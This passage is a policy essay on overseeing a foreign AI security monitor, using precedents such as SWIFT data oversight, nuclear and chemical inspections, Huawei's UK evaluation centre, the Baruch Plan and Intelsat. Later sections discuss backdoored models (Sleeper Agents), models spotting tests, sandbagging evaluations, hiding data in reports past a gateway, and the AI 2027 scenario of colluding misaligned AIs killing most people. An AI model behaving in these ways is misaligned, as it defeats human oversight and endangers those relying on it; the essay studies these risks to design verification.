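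A dispute over an earlier audit exposed a more serious weakness, which was that the United States could block European oversight of a European agency. In 2012 Europol refused to publish its supervisory body's second report on the SWIFT checks, and a member of the European Parliament complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman had a legal right to inspect the report, but the United States refused its consent. It based its refusal on "technical modalities" it had agreed with the Commission, which never submitted them to Parliament or the member states for approval. These barred Europol from sharing any information from the US Treasury without the Treasury's written permission. The Ombudsman closed the case in 2014 without seeing the report.

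The checks also covered only requests and searches made under the agreement, so Europol and the overseers could not have settled whether the United States was getting data outside it. In 2013, press reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, alleged that the NSA had tapped SWIFT directly. Parliament voted 280 to 254 to call for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission accepted American assurances instead.

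Europeans had a practical reason to continue. During the period covered by the 2022 review, they asked the Treasury for 508 searches and received 47,845 leads. Almost half of the leads from all searches went to Europol, which also approves the requests. Because Europol benefits from the data, it has little reason to refuse them.

### Which terms moved control to Europe

| Term | Who gained control |
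|---|---|
| Europol must approve a request before SWIFT sends data | Europe |
| Overseers may block a search | Mostly Europe, though Washington must agree to the Commission's choice of overseer |
| Washington needs a member state's consent to share data about its citizens with other countries | Europe, except in emergencies |
| The Treasury must approve any sharing of the information it gives Europol | Washington |
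| The Treasury assesses which data are still useful | Washington |
| Either side may leave with six months' notice, but the Treasury keeps data it already has, under the same safeguards | Both, though Europe cannot recall the data |

Europeans gained most where they could stop something before it happened, but Washington kept control of the information they needed to judge whether to stop it. The supervisory body identified a deeper limit in 2013, a "clear tension" between keeping requests narrow and running a programme that depended on massive data sets, mostly about people who were not under suspicion. Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement* quotes the body as leaving that question to legislators.

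### The same terms for an AI monitor

Advance approval would work for an AI monitor if the logs stayed in the host's network until the host released them. Waiting two days for each alert would be far too slow, so the host could approve each type of log once and review only changes. Similarly, the EDPS recommended that the Treasury mark what was new in the SWIFT requests, which were long and changed little from month to month.

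The 2010 agreement's rules on searching would not work for an AI monitor. They forbid "data mining or any other type of algorithmic or automated profiling" and require an analyst to suspect someone before looking, whereas the monitor's main task is to examine everybody's traffic for attacks that nobody has noticed yet. The host would have to limit what leaves the system instead. The monitor could read every approved log but send abroad only details that fit an agreed definition of a threat. This protects people less, because the monitor has still read their traffic and the parties may disagree about the definition.

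Human overseers could check everything the monitor sends, but not everything it reads. The four overseers in Washington dealt with about 39 searches per working day. If a monitor examined a million log entries a day and each took a person one minute to check, the host would need more than 2,000 overseers. If the monitor sent 200 findings abroad a day and each took five minutes, two or three people could check them all. The Washington overseers finished their checks within one working day, which is too long during an attack. The host should therefore receive its own copy of each finding immediately, and only the foreign copies should wait for the check.

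Giving the host a right to refuse onward transfer would suit logs but could do harm with software flaws, because other users would remain exposed if the host could stop anyone from telling the software's maker. The parties could let the host control whatever identifies its machines and staff, but require that a description of the flaw go to the maker by a fixed date. The host would also need to know who receives its information. During the 2022 review period, the Treasury gave 132 reports to countries outside the EU, and the reviewers did not receive a list of those countries.

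The 2010 agreement also requires the Treasury to pass relevant information to Europeans without waiting for a request. If developers had been under a similar duty, Australia's government could have learned of the Medicare breach sooner.

Washington's veto over shared information would be the worst term to copy. Every finding comes from the developer's model, so the developer or the home state could claim a say over all of them. To prevent this, the agreement could name the courts, auditors and parliamentary committees that may always see findings, and legislators could insist on approving its technical annexes. Publishing totals would also help, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls for developers to disclose aggregate performance figures for their models. The Treasury will not publish detailed SWIFT volumes because terrorists might learn which kinds of message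 to avoid. Attackers could learn the same from a detailed list of what a monitor catches, but much less from the number of findings and the names of the agencies that received them.

The Treasury can delete a payment message from a database, but developers cannot yet reliably remove the influence of particular logs from a trained model. A host that wants to prevent this influence must forbid training on its logs from the start. The developer will probably resist, because records of real attacks would improve the model for every customer. The two sides might compromise by letting the developer train on samples of malicious code that do not identify the host.

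The 2010 agreement promised American help if the EU built its own system to search the data in Europe. In November 2013 the Commission decided that the case for such a system was not clear enough, and Europeans kept asking Washington to run searches on their behalf. A host that wants its own staff to analyse the findings should secure that right when it signs, because it will have less reason to pay for its own system once useful leads start arriving from abroad.

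## Checking that the system does only what was agreed

An agreement can name everyone who may receive a monitor's findings, but the host still has to check whether anyone else receives them. It also needs evidence that the system is not copying files for a foreign intelligence service or waiting for a command to damage the network. The developer and the home state will want evidence that the host has not used the model for attacks, because a model that finds flaws in a ministry's own software can find them equally well in a neighbouring state's.

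Reassuring the host may require the developer to reveal how its model works, while reassuring the provider may require the host to reveal what its officials have used the model for. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the provider can see every request, but the host cannot see what else happens to its data. Running the model on the host's computers lets the host watch everything that leaves the building, but the provider then learns nothing about how the model is used unless the host allows an inspection.

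### What arms inspectors may see

Arms inspectors have worked for decades under rules called managed access, which let the inspected party protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. The best-known version belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Until the 1990s its inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had an extensive secret weapons programme, which they had almost entirely missed on annual visits to its declared sites, according to Congressional Research Service (2017).

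In 1997 the agency's members adopted a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that choose to accept it. According to IAEA (2026), the protocol was in force for 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear body, at the end of 2025. Another 12 states, including Iran, had signed it but not brought it into force.

Under the protocol, inspectors can ask to enter any place on a declared nuclear site. They normally give 24 hours' notice in writing, with their reasons. If they are already on the site for another inspection, they can give two hours' notice or, in exceptional cases, less. They may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and attach seals. They may also name any other location in the country and take samples there. A state that cannot let them in must try to meet their requirements at a neighbouring location or by other means.

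The state also has the right to reject individual inspectors and to send its own officials along, as long as they cause no delay. It can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, keep a site safe, or stop the spread of knowledge that would help others build weapons. But these arrangements must not prevent the inspectors from credibly establishing that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

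The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a stronger power on paper. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends a team that includes nobody from either country. Under the rules, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands and can dispute the boundary of the site. It must let the team inside within 108 hours of landing, so a state that used all the time allowed would have at least five days to prepare.

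To stop anyone from removing evidence in the meantime, the state must begin recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival. Once the inspectors reach the site, they can check these vehicles themselves, though not people or private cars. Inside, the state may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off its computers
- limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present
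- let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings to enter

In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has shielded is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover. It may take measures to protect national security but not use them to hide a breach.

An AI agreement could borrow several of these techniques. Inspectors could check a log for randomly chosen days, as they now check randomly chosen buildings. A program could search the log and report only whether the system had contacted an outside address, as the chemical test reports only listed substances. But a right to log off the computers would defeat an inspection of AI. The timetable would not work either, because an operator can replace a model in minutes. The parties would need a tamper-resistant record starting on the first day of service, before any complaint.

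Updating the rules quickly enough would also be difficult. The IAEA's board can amend the protocol's lists of reportable activities and equipment on the advice of experts, and the changes take effect four months later. That is quick for an international agreement, but new versions of Mythos appeared roughly every two and a half months.

### Why states leave the strongest power unused

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect (OPCW, 2025). In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request a challenge inspection. Members have preferred milder methods. UNIDIR (2023) describes responses from informal clarification to technical assistance, and considers that the OPCW has successfully managed various shortfalls this way.

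A state that requests a challenge inspection is publicly accusing another state, and it may turn out to be wrong. It must also explain the evidence behind its request, which may expose an intelligence source. The OPCW's executive council can then stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority. Confrontation also went badly for the IAEA in February 1993, when it demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. The government refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

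A power that nobody uses may still deter violations, but Syria's record suggests it does not deter all of them. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, which the OPCW then helped to dismantle. OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme and still need visits. OPCW staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025, and in January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. No inspection power had opened those sites while Bashar al-Assad ruled, and the visits and the handover were possible because his government had fallen in December 2024.

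The parties to an AI agreement would therefore be unwise to rely on a right of inspection so dramatic that either would hesitate to use it. Frequent, routine checks would be easier to ask for, since asking would not imply an accusation.

### The British centre that examined Huawei's code

Britain tried routine inspection of foreign technology for a decade. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied equipment to British telephone networks, and officials feared that the Chinese government might use it to spy or to shut the networks down. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. The centre's staff held British security clearances and could read the company's source code, the instructions its programmers had written.

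This design protected both sides' secrets fairly well. Huawei did not have to hand its code to a government agency, and Britain could rely on engineers it had vetted. An oversight board began work in 2014 and published its first annual report in March 2015. A senior British cybersecurity official chaired the board, and its members included Huawei executives. Outside auditors checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

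In its 2019 report, the board wrote that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks to national security. The centre had found serious defects in how Huawei wrote software. One product contained 70 complete copies of four versions of the same encryption library, which made it very hard to know whether an engineer had repaired every copy. British officials worried that any competent attacker could exploit the defects, though they did not believe that the Chinese government had planted them.

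The centre also struggled to match the code it inspected to the software in use. The inspectors read source code, which another program must translate into machine instructions before a computer can run it. To check that the software in the telephone networks came from the code they had read, the inspectors had to translate that code themselves and compare the result with Huawei's, but Huawei's process did not reliably produce the same result twice. Nine years after the centre opened, the board still could not be confident that the code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks.

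In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The United States had pressed for a ban, but the official reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, which would make the centre's knowledge of the old products much less useful for assessing the new ones.

The centre did find flaws, and it was unusually honest with ministers about what remained unknown. But it still could not offer full assurance, even with nine years, cleared staff, a supplier eager to keep its customers and code that people could read. A government that inspects a foreign AI monitor should expect less assurance than the centre could give.

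### Why AI models are harder to inspect

With AI, the Huawei centre's problem is nearly reversed, because matching the inspected model to the running one is the easier part. A computer can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single digit of the file. If the hash of the inspected weights equals the hash of the weights in use, the two are almost certainly identical. But an inspector who has the right file still cannot tell what the model will do by reading it line by line, because the weights are billions of numbers.

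The numbers may also contain a deliberate trap. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer, or someone who had infiltrated it, could train a monitor to ignore any intruder whose traffic carried a certain mark. The host would discover this only by chance, because it would not know which mark to try.

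Inspectors therefore have to test how the model behaves, and a model may behave differently in a test. Researchers reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though less well than people. Developers' safety reports from 2025 and 2026 also describe models writing in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. Good behaviour in an obvious test is now weaker evidence than it used to be, although these findings do not show that the models were hiding anything. A host could make its tests more convincing by replaying real traffic from its own network with a known attack added.

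Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer might also make its model underperform on purpose. Evaluators would then have to show that they had drawn out everything the model could do, which Scher and Thiergart think may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

Inspectors would need to check the system again after each update, because a new hash shows that the file has changed but not whether the change matters. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure version histories that would show whether one model is a slightly altered copy of another. This would help inspectors decide what to examine first, but a small change to the weights can sometimes cause a large change in behaviour. A developer can also change what a monitor does without touching the weights, by giving it new instructions or new software tools. These surrounding programs are ordinary code, so inspectors would face the same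 difficulty with them as the Huawei centre did.

### Six ways to check an AI agreement

Baker and colleagues give the most systematic account of how one state could check another's AI activities. They divide the task into four questions: whether the inspected party used its chips as it declared, whether the declared models and data complied with the rules, whether it used its known data centres for anything undeclared, and whether it has hidden data centres.

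A violator will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time, a forbidden model 80%, undeclared use of a known data centre 70% and a hidden data centre 30%. A careful violator would build a hidden data centre, and the system would catch it only 30% of the time, even if inspectors improved the other three rates.

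Baker and colleagues therefore identify six methods that could each be used to answer all four questions, so that if one fails, another can replace it. Scher and Thiergart discuss many of the same methods and estimate how long some would take to develop.

| Method | What it observes | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A signed record of the model, code and data that a chip used | Anything, if an attacker breaks the chip's security | Early versions exist, but probably would not stop a determined state |
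| Network taps between chips | A sample of the data that chips exchange | Work inside a single chip, and encrypted data if nobody shares the key | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with partial re-running of declared work | How much computing took place, and whether the declared results are reproducible | Small jobs within the margin of error, and results faked to pass the re-run | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
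| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and are willing to report | Violations by a few loyal people | Less than a year |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | Well-prepared liars | Less than a year |
| National intelligence | Secrets from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Well-guarded projects | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

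If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and were independent, together they would catch it 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. But the methods are not always independent, because a government that confined a violation to a dozen trusted officials could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

The chip-based method would reveal the most, because the chip itself would record what it had done, but it has a poor security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules, even though the module had a high security certification. If existing chips proved unsafe, replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million chips, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

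Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. But each side might suspect the other of hiding spying equipment in the devices, so both would have to approve the design and take apart a random sample.

The methods that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for a version of Gemini, so a developer that broke the rules might struggle to keep everyone quiet. As AI takes over more of the work of building AI, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers, but few governments would want their own citizens to have that guarantee.

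#### Managed access for computers

Some of these methods require inspectors to run tests on secret material. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the two sides guard together. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, so it knows they run the tests faithfully. The inspected side controls the room around them and limits what information may leave, perhaps to a single answer of "compliant" or "not compliant", even though large amounts go in.

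Confidential Computing, a feature of some modern chips, is meant to do the same without a guarded room. The chip runs only a program that both sides have approved, keeps each side's data hidden from the other and signs the result. UK AISI has tried this in a pilot programme with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. The same feature could compare hashes to confirm that the model in service is the one a government tested. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected this to take one to four years. They thought the problem was nearly solved in principle, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a state with physical access to them.

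Human inspectors remember what they have read, which worries the party they inspect. Both reports therefore consider using an AI auditor, whose memory the parties could erase after it gives its answer. The auditor could examine far more material than a person and follow up anything suspicious. But the parties would then face their original problem again, because they would have to agree that the auditor itself was honest and competent.

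### Which methods suit a single monitor

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, but a monitor in one ministry might run on a few servers. At that scale, power meters could not distinguish misuse from measurement error, and too few people would be involved to rely on whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think only chip features and network taps might work on small deployments.

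The host only needs to know what this one system does inside its network, which is easier to check than whether the developer has a secret data centre somewhere. If the monitor runs on the host's computers, the host can make everything that leaves pass through a gateway it controls, and block any message it cannot read. A dishonest monitor could then send out much less information, and the host could set this up with existing equipment. The gateway would not prove that the model is honest, because a monitor could still overlook a particular intruder or hide information in the wording of an ordinary report.

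The provider has the harder task when the host holds a copy. It could require the system to keep a sealed log of every session, which auditors would sample. If a host misuses the system in a share m of its sessions and auditors read n sessions chosen at random, they will come across at least one misuse with probability

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If one session in a thousand is an attack on somebody else, reading 1,000 sessions gives a 63% chance of finding one, and reading 5,000 gives more than 99%. Under managed access, names and file contents could stay hidden unless a session looked suspicious. The auditors would also have to recognise an attack, but a search for flaws in a program looks much the same whether the host means to repair the program or break into it.

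The calculation also assumes that every session is in the log. A host that secretly copied the weights to another building could run unlogged sessions there. The provider would then have to detect hidden data centres after all, and these would be far too small to show up in satellite images or power records. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising answer is to secure the weights so well that they never leave a few monitored places. They estimate this would take one to five years, and it would require protection against the host's own staff.

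For now, the provider's check is much more reliable if the model stays on the developer's computers, but the host's check is much more reliable if the model runs elsewhere. A possible compromise is to keep the model with the developer but filter what the host sends to it. This works better for a system that searches open-source code than for one that needs to read a government's live traffic.

### Treaty-following AI

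If outsiders cannot easily check how a state uses an AI system, the system itself could perhaps refuse to break the rules. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that obey their government's instructions except when doing so would breach a particular treaty. The idea extends earlier work on AI that follows domestic law. The treaty would serve as a reference text for the model, much like the written principles that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already use to guide their models' behaviour.

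The article argues mainly that a state would have less need to inspect its rival's orders to AI agents if it knew the agents would refuse forbidden ones. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. A model could also apply a detailed rule in every case, whereas officials might forget it or look for a loophole. A treaty-following monitor could protect both the host and the provider, because it would refuse an order from the home state to copy the host's files and an order from the host to attack a neighbour.

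Someone would still have to interpret the treaty. The article considers having the model apply the usual rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which call for reading a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of its purpose. It also considers having states write treaties specifically for AI, with their own rules of interpretation and a body to settle disputes.

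The illustrative facility agreement bans scanning computers outside the host's listed networks. Suppose an attack comes from a server abroad, and a host official tells the monitor to send that server one message to check whether it is still active. An engineer might call that a scan, while a lawyer might argue that the clause exists to prevent hostile probing and that this is self-defence. The monitor must decide immediately, but the case would not reach the arbitrator for 60 days.

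In practice the developer would interpret the agreement first, because its staff would train the model on examples of what counts as a breach. This would give the developer much of the power of a residual right, whatever the agreement's terms. The host and the home state could reduce that power by jointly writing several hundred disputed cases and requiring every new version to answer them correctly. They could also have the monitor refuse whenever the parties' readings differed. That would be safe for neighbours, but an attacker who knew the disputed clauses could exploit the refusals.

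Treaty-following AI also depends on the verification it is supposed to replace. Each party must confirm that the other's agents follow the treaty and that nobody has swapped them for agents that do not. A state that holds the weights could retrain the model to ignore the treaty, or search for wording that tricks it into breaking the treaty. Scher and Thiergart, who considered a similar proposal, thought that enough research might make current models resistant to such tricks within a few years. They estimated one to 100 years for the general approach, with a question mark, because nobody knows how hard it will be to give more advanced systems reliable values. Even so, they thought it might be cheap enough to be worth trying before it was robust.

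The article claims only that the idea would be valuable if states could overcome the technical, legal and political obstacles. It excludes agents that private companies deploy, but in most of the arrangements discussed so far, a company runs the system, so the parties would first have to agree on whose instructions it follows.

### A treaty model that fails in fiction

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes one way such an arrangement could go wrong. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each depend on an AI system far more capable than any human, and neither system shares its government's goals. The two systems negotiate an end to the arms race and jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to keep the peace and serve both countries. Engineers install it in stages, replacing chips in American and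 Chinese data centres at the same pace so that neither side gains an advantage. But Consensus-1 is built to carry out a bargain between the two AI systems, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

In the story, each government can verify that the other has replaced its old system, a check similar to counting missiles. But they can't determine the new system's goals, and the only advisers able to examine it are the systems that built it.

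The scenario assumes that AI will become vastly more capable than people and that its developers will fail to control its goals. It is fiction, not evidence of how likely these outcomes are. Scher and Thiergart do share one of the concerns it raises, since they expect most of their own methods would not withstand a superintelligent system.

A much weaker AI system could cause a milder version of the same failure. If a host used one American model to decide whether another was safe, the host could miss a flaw that both share. It could reduce that risk by using auditors from different developers and by keeping some checks that don't involve AI, such as a gateway that blocks every unapproved address.

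## Placing the system under an international body

A host that distrusts a foreign developer might still accept a monitor that belongs to an international organisation in which the host has a vote. The organisation could own the system or direct one that a company still owns. If no single country controlled the system's computers, no government could end the service by sending a letter to one company, as Washington did in June 2026. But the members would first have to agree on voting, funding, staffing, access for poorer states, and penalties for members that break the rules.

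Voting rules determine which states can pass or block the body's decisions. Suppose a leading state holds a share s of the votes and a decision needs a share q. The state can block a decision alone if s is greater than 1 − q, and it needs a further q − s from other states to pass one. With 40% of the votes and a two-thirds rule, it can block any decision but needs about another 27% to pass one. If 190 states had one vote each, the state that built the system would hold about 0.5% of the votes, and it would probably keep the system under its own control.

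A member that pays most of the bills has influence beyond its votes because it can leave and take its contributions with it, as the United States did when it left the WHO in January 2026. Charging members by how much they use the system spreads the cost, but a poor country under heavy attack might then owe more than it could pay unless richer members subsidised it. Staffing raises the exposure problem again, since engineers from rival countries would work on the same model and learn its weaknesses.

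The hardest matter to settle is how the body can act against a member. A body that only reports violations leaves the response to its members. If it can also shut down a member's data centre, it has a power governments have almost never given to outsiders. The United States proposed an international authority with comparable powers over atomic energy in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants to help prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was a member. In their report that March, the consultants rejected a system in which states ran atomic industry and inspectors checked on it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*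 (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes their unanimous conclusion that there was "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection. Inspectors would have had to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of the same science, and the consultants expected the resulting arguments to wreck any agreement.

They instead proposed an international authority that would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could still do safer work under licence. The authority's monopoly would have made inspection much easier, because any mine or enrichment plant outside its control would have been illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries. If a government had seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would have been alerted and would have had plants on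 their own territory with which to respond.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added punishment for violators. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". With a veto, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have blocked action against itself. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

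Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would stay. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic international inspection of declared sites, but it never accepted international ownership. On 30 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks were deadlocked by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

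Historians still disagree about why the plan failed. Some blame Baruch's demand to remove the veto, which Acheson had thought unwise. Without a veto, a council in which most members sided with the United States could have punished the Soviet Union. But the Soviets would still have objected to international ownership even if Baruch had dropped this demand.

The order of the steps was a deeper problem. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that others were not arming. Inspections would also have exposed the Soviet Union, a very closed country, to its main rival, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

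Another explanation is that no terms would have worked because Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the commission voted. These facts are good evidence that the Soviet Union had an attractive outside option, though they do not prove that Stalin would have refused every offer. American leaders may also have felt little urgency to reach a deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Truman insisted the Soviets would "never" develop their own bomb, although Oppenheimer told him they soon would. If both governments preferred their outside options, there was no bargaining range, and a better veto clause would not have created one.

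### Intelsat

In 1964 the United States placed another strategic technology, satellite communications, under an international body, and this time the arrangement worked. The body, Intelsat, owned and ran the world's first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the American government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T, which had announced plans for its own system in 1960, from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

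Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962 as a private company with public duties. Telephone and telegraph carriers could hold half of its shares and the general public the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before there was any international agreement, so the United States could have gone ahead alone.

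It chose to negotiate with western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia instead, and they signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members invested money in the system and paid to use it. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Each member's companies could also win contracts in proportion to that member's investment if they matched other bidders on price and quality.

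Comsat managed the network and held most of the votes. Vote shares depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted some long-distance domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico increased the American share. Forethought gives an initial American share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because new members could take at most 17% of the votes, which would have reduced 60.1% to 49.9%. Other accounts give an initial share of 61%, which would have fallen to 50.6%.

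The Americans could block anything but could not take major decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not prevent it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

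The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That year the members began negotiating a permanent treaty, as the interim agreements required. They finished in May 1971 after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The treaty, which appears in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect on 12 February 1973.

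| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Permanent treaty, in force 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 60% at first, and always more than half | No more than 40% on the board, however much the United States used the system |
| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5%, or sometimes 8.5% | At least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all board members except three |
| Management | Comsat | A director general whom the board appoints, with up to six years to set up the new organisation |
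| Smaller states | Votes in proportion to use | One vote each in the meeting of investors. Five or more from one region could share a seat on the board |
| Rival regional systems | Forbidden | Possible after a set procedure |

With 40% of the votes under the cap, the United States could still prevent others from reaching two-thirds. But the treaty also let all but three board members pass a decision, regardless of how many votes they held. The United States could therefore no longer block a decision alone and needed at least three other members on its side. On a board of 20, for example, 17 members could overrule the United States and two allies.

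Who managed the network mattered as much as who had the votes. While Comsat, an American company, ran the network, it prepared the plans and handled the contracts on which other members voted. The treaty gave those tasks to a director general, who answered to the board and had to contract out technical work as far as practicable. Companies from various countries could do this work. For an AI security system, the equivalent step would be to take control of updates away from the original developer. This would be harder because the developer's staff know the model best.

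Intelsat also served poorer members well. It charged every user the same rate for the same type of service, so a small country paid no more per telephone circuit than the United States did. This rule later weakened the organisation. When competition from fibre-optic cables and regional satellites forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere. The Cold War had also ended, so the United States had much less reason to pay for influence in developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

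### Why the United States gave way, and what AI lacks

The United States conceded partly because a network imposed on others would have been poor propaganda. It also needed other countries' cooperation, since each had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and every state had one vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies.

American negotiators also expected their lead to shrink, so they accepted less influence later in return for speed and control at the start, when the members would choose the type of satellite. AT&T was working on satellites that moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations to track them. Washington preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because poor countries and military units could use simpler stations. The members chose the type Washington preferred, and the choice was hard to reverse after the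 launches, so losing votes in 1973 mattered less to Washington.

A government that leads in AI may never reach a point when it can safely give up control, because each update can change what the system does. Forethought adds that the US government would be less willing to give up long-term influence in exchange for early control if it expected its lead to grow.

Military use is another difference between Intelsat and an AI security system. Armed forces built separate satellites for their secret communications, and the Intelsat treaty text published in the United Nations Treaty Series excluded military purposes from the specialised services that Intelsat could offer. States could therefore share the civilian network without sharing the military ones. A model that finds software flaws may have no purely civilian version.

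The US government also has less control over who owns AI than it had over who owned communications satellites. In the 1960s it controlled every American launcher, and it created Comsat by law before a satellite communications market existed. Today companies own the leading models and most of the chips. To transfer these to an international body, a government would have to buy them, force the companies to sell, or persuade the companies that joining was worth more than staying independent.

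AI offers better conditions for a deal in one respect, because some allies now have more to bargain with. In the 1960s, European governments briefly considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but they lacked the technology. Today the United States relies on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make advanced chips and on a Dutch one, ASML, for the machines that make them. The allies' stronger position may also slow the talks, because they can hold out for better terms.

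### Current designs for an AI body

Researchers have proposed several international arrangements for AI. Most concern who may build the most advanced models, so working out what they would mean for guardian systems requires some inference.

Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the 1946 idea as an "International Monopoly". One organisation would control something essential to advanced AI, such as the supply of the best chips, and only it could build the most powerful systems. It would presumably own any guardian system as well. As with uranium, the guardian's task would be fairly simple, because it would look for large computing facilities outside the organisation's control instead of judging what each country was doing with its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an agreement to stop dangerous AI from spreading beyond a few powers would be more feasible, because it has the strongest precedent, the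 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Their main worry about a monopoly is that one or more states could capture the organisation, or that it could seize power itself. As safeguards, they suggest that major powers could each hold an electronic key, so that no large training run could start without their consent, and that the organisation could put its computers where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. The keys are the better safeguard for a guardian, because a missile strike would also end its protection of every country that relied on it. But being able to block training would not by itself let the major powers control what a finished model does.

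In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill outlines a version based on Intelsat and calls it a work in progress. A small group of democracies would together develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at almost all economically useful mental work. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the group would ban the most advanced AI training elsewhere. In the version on Forethought's website, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he argues that most of the benefit would come from a monopoly that also stops the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. A 52% share for the United States seems to work against preventing dictatorship there, so he would divide control over the computers and the model's weights among the members. A majority of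 votes would then not give the United States physical possession of everything. A host country outside the group would still depend on a system that other countries owned.

#### Pausing when tests show a danger

Other researchers would leave development with companies and states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that covers every model, civilian or military, trained with more than a set amount of computing. National AI safety institutes, such as UK AISI, would set the threshold and test the models during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would need the United States and China to join.

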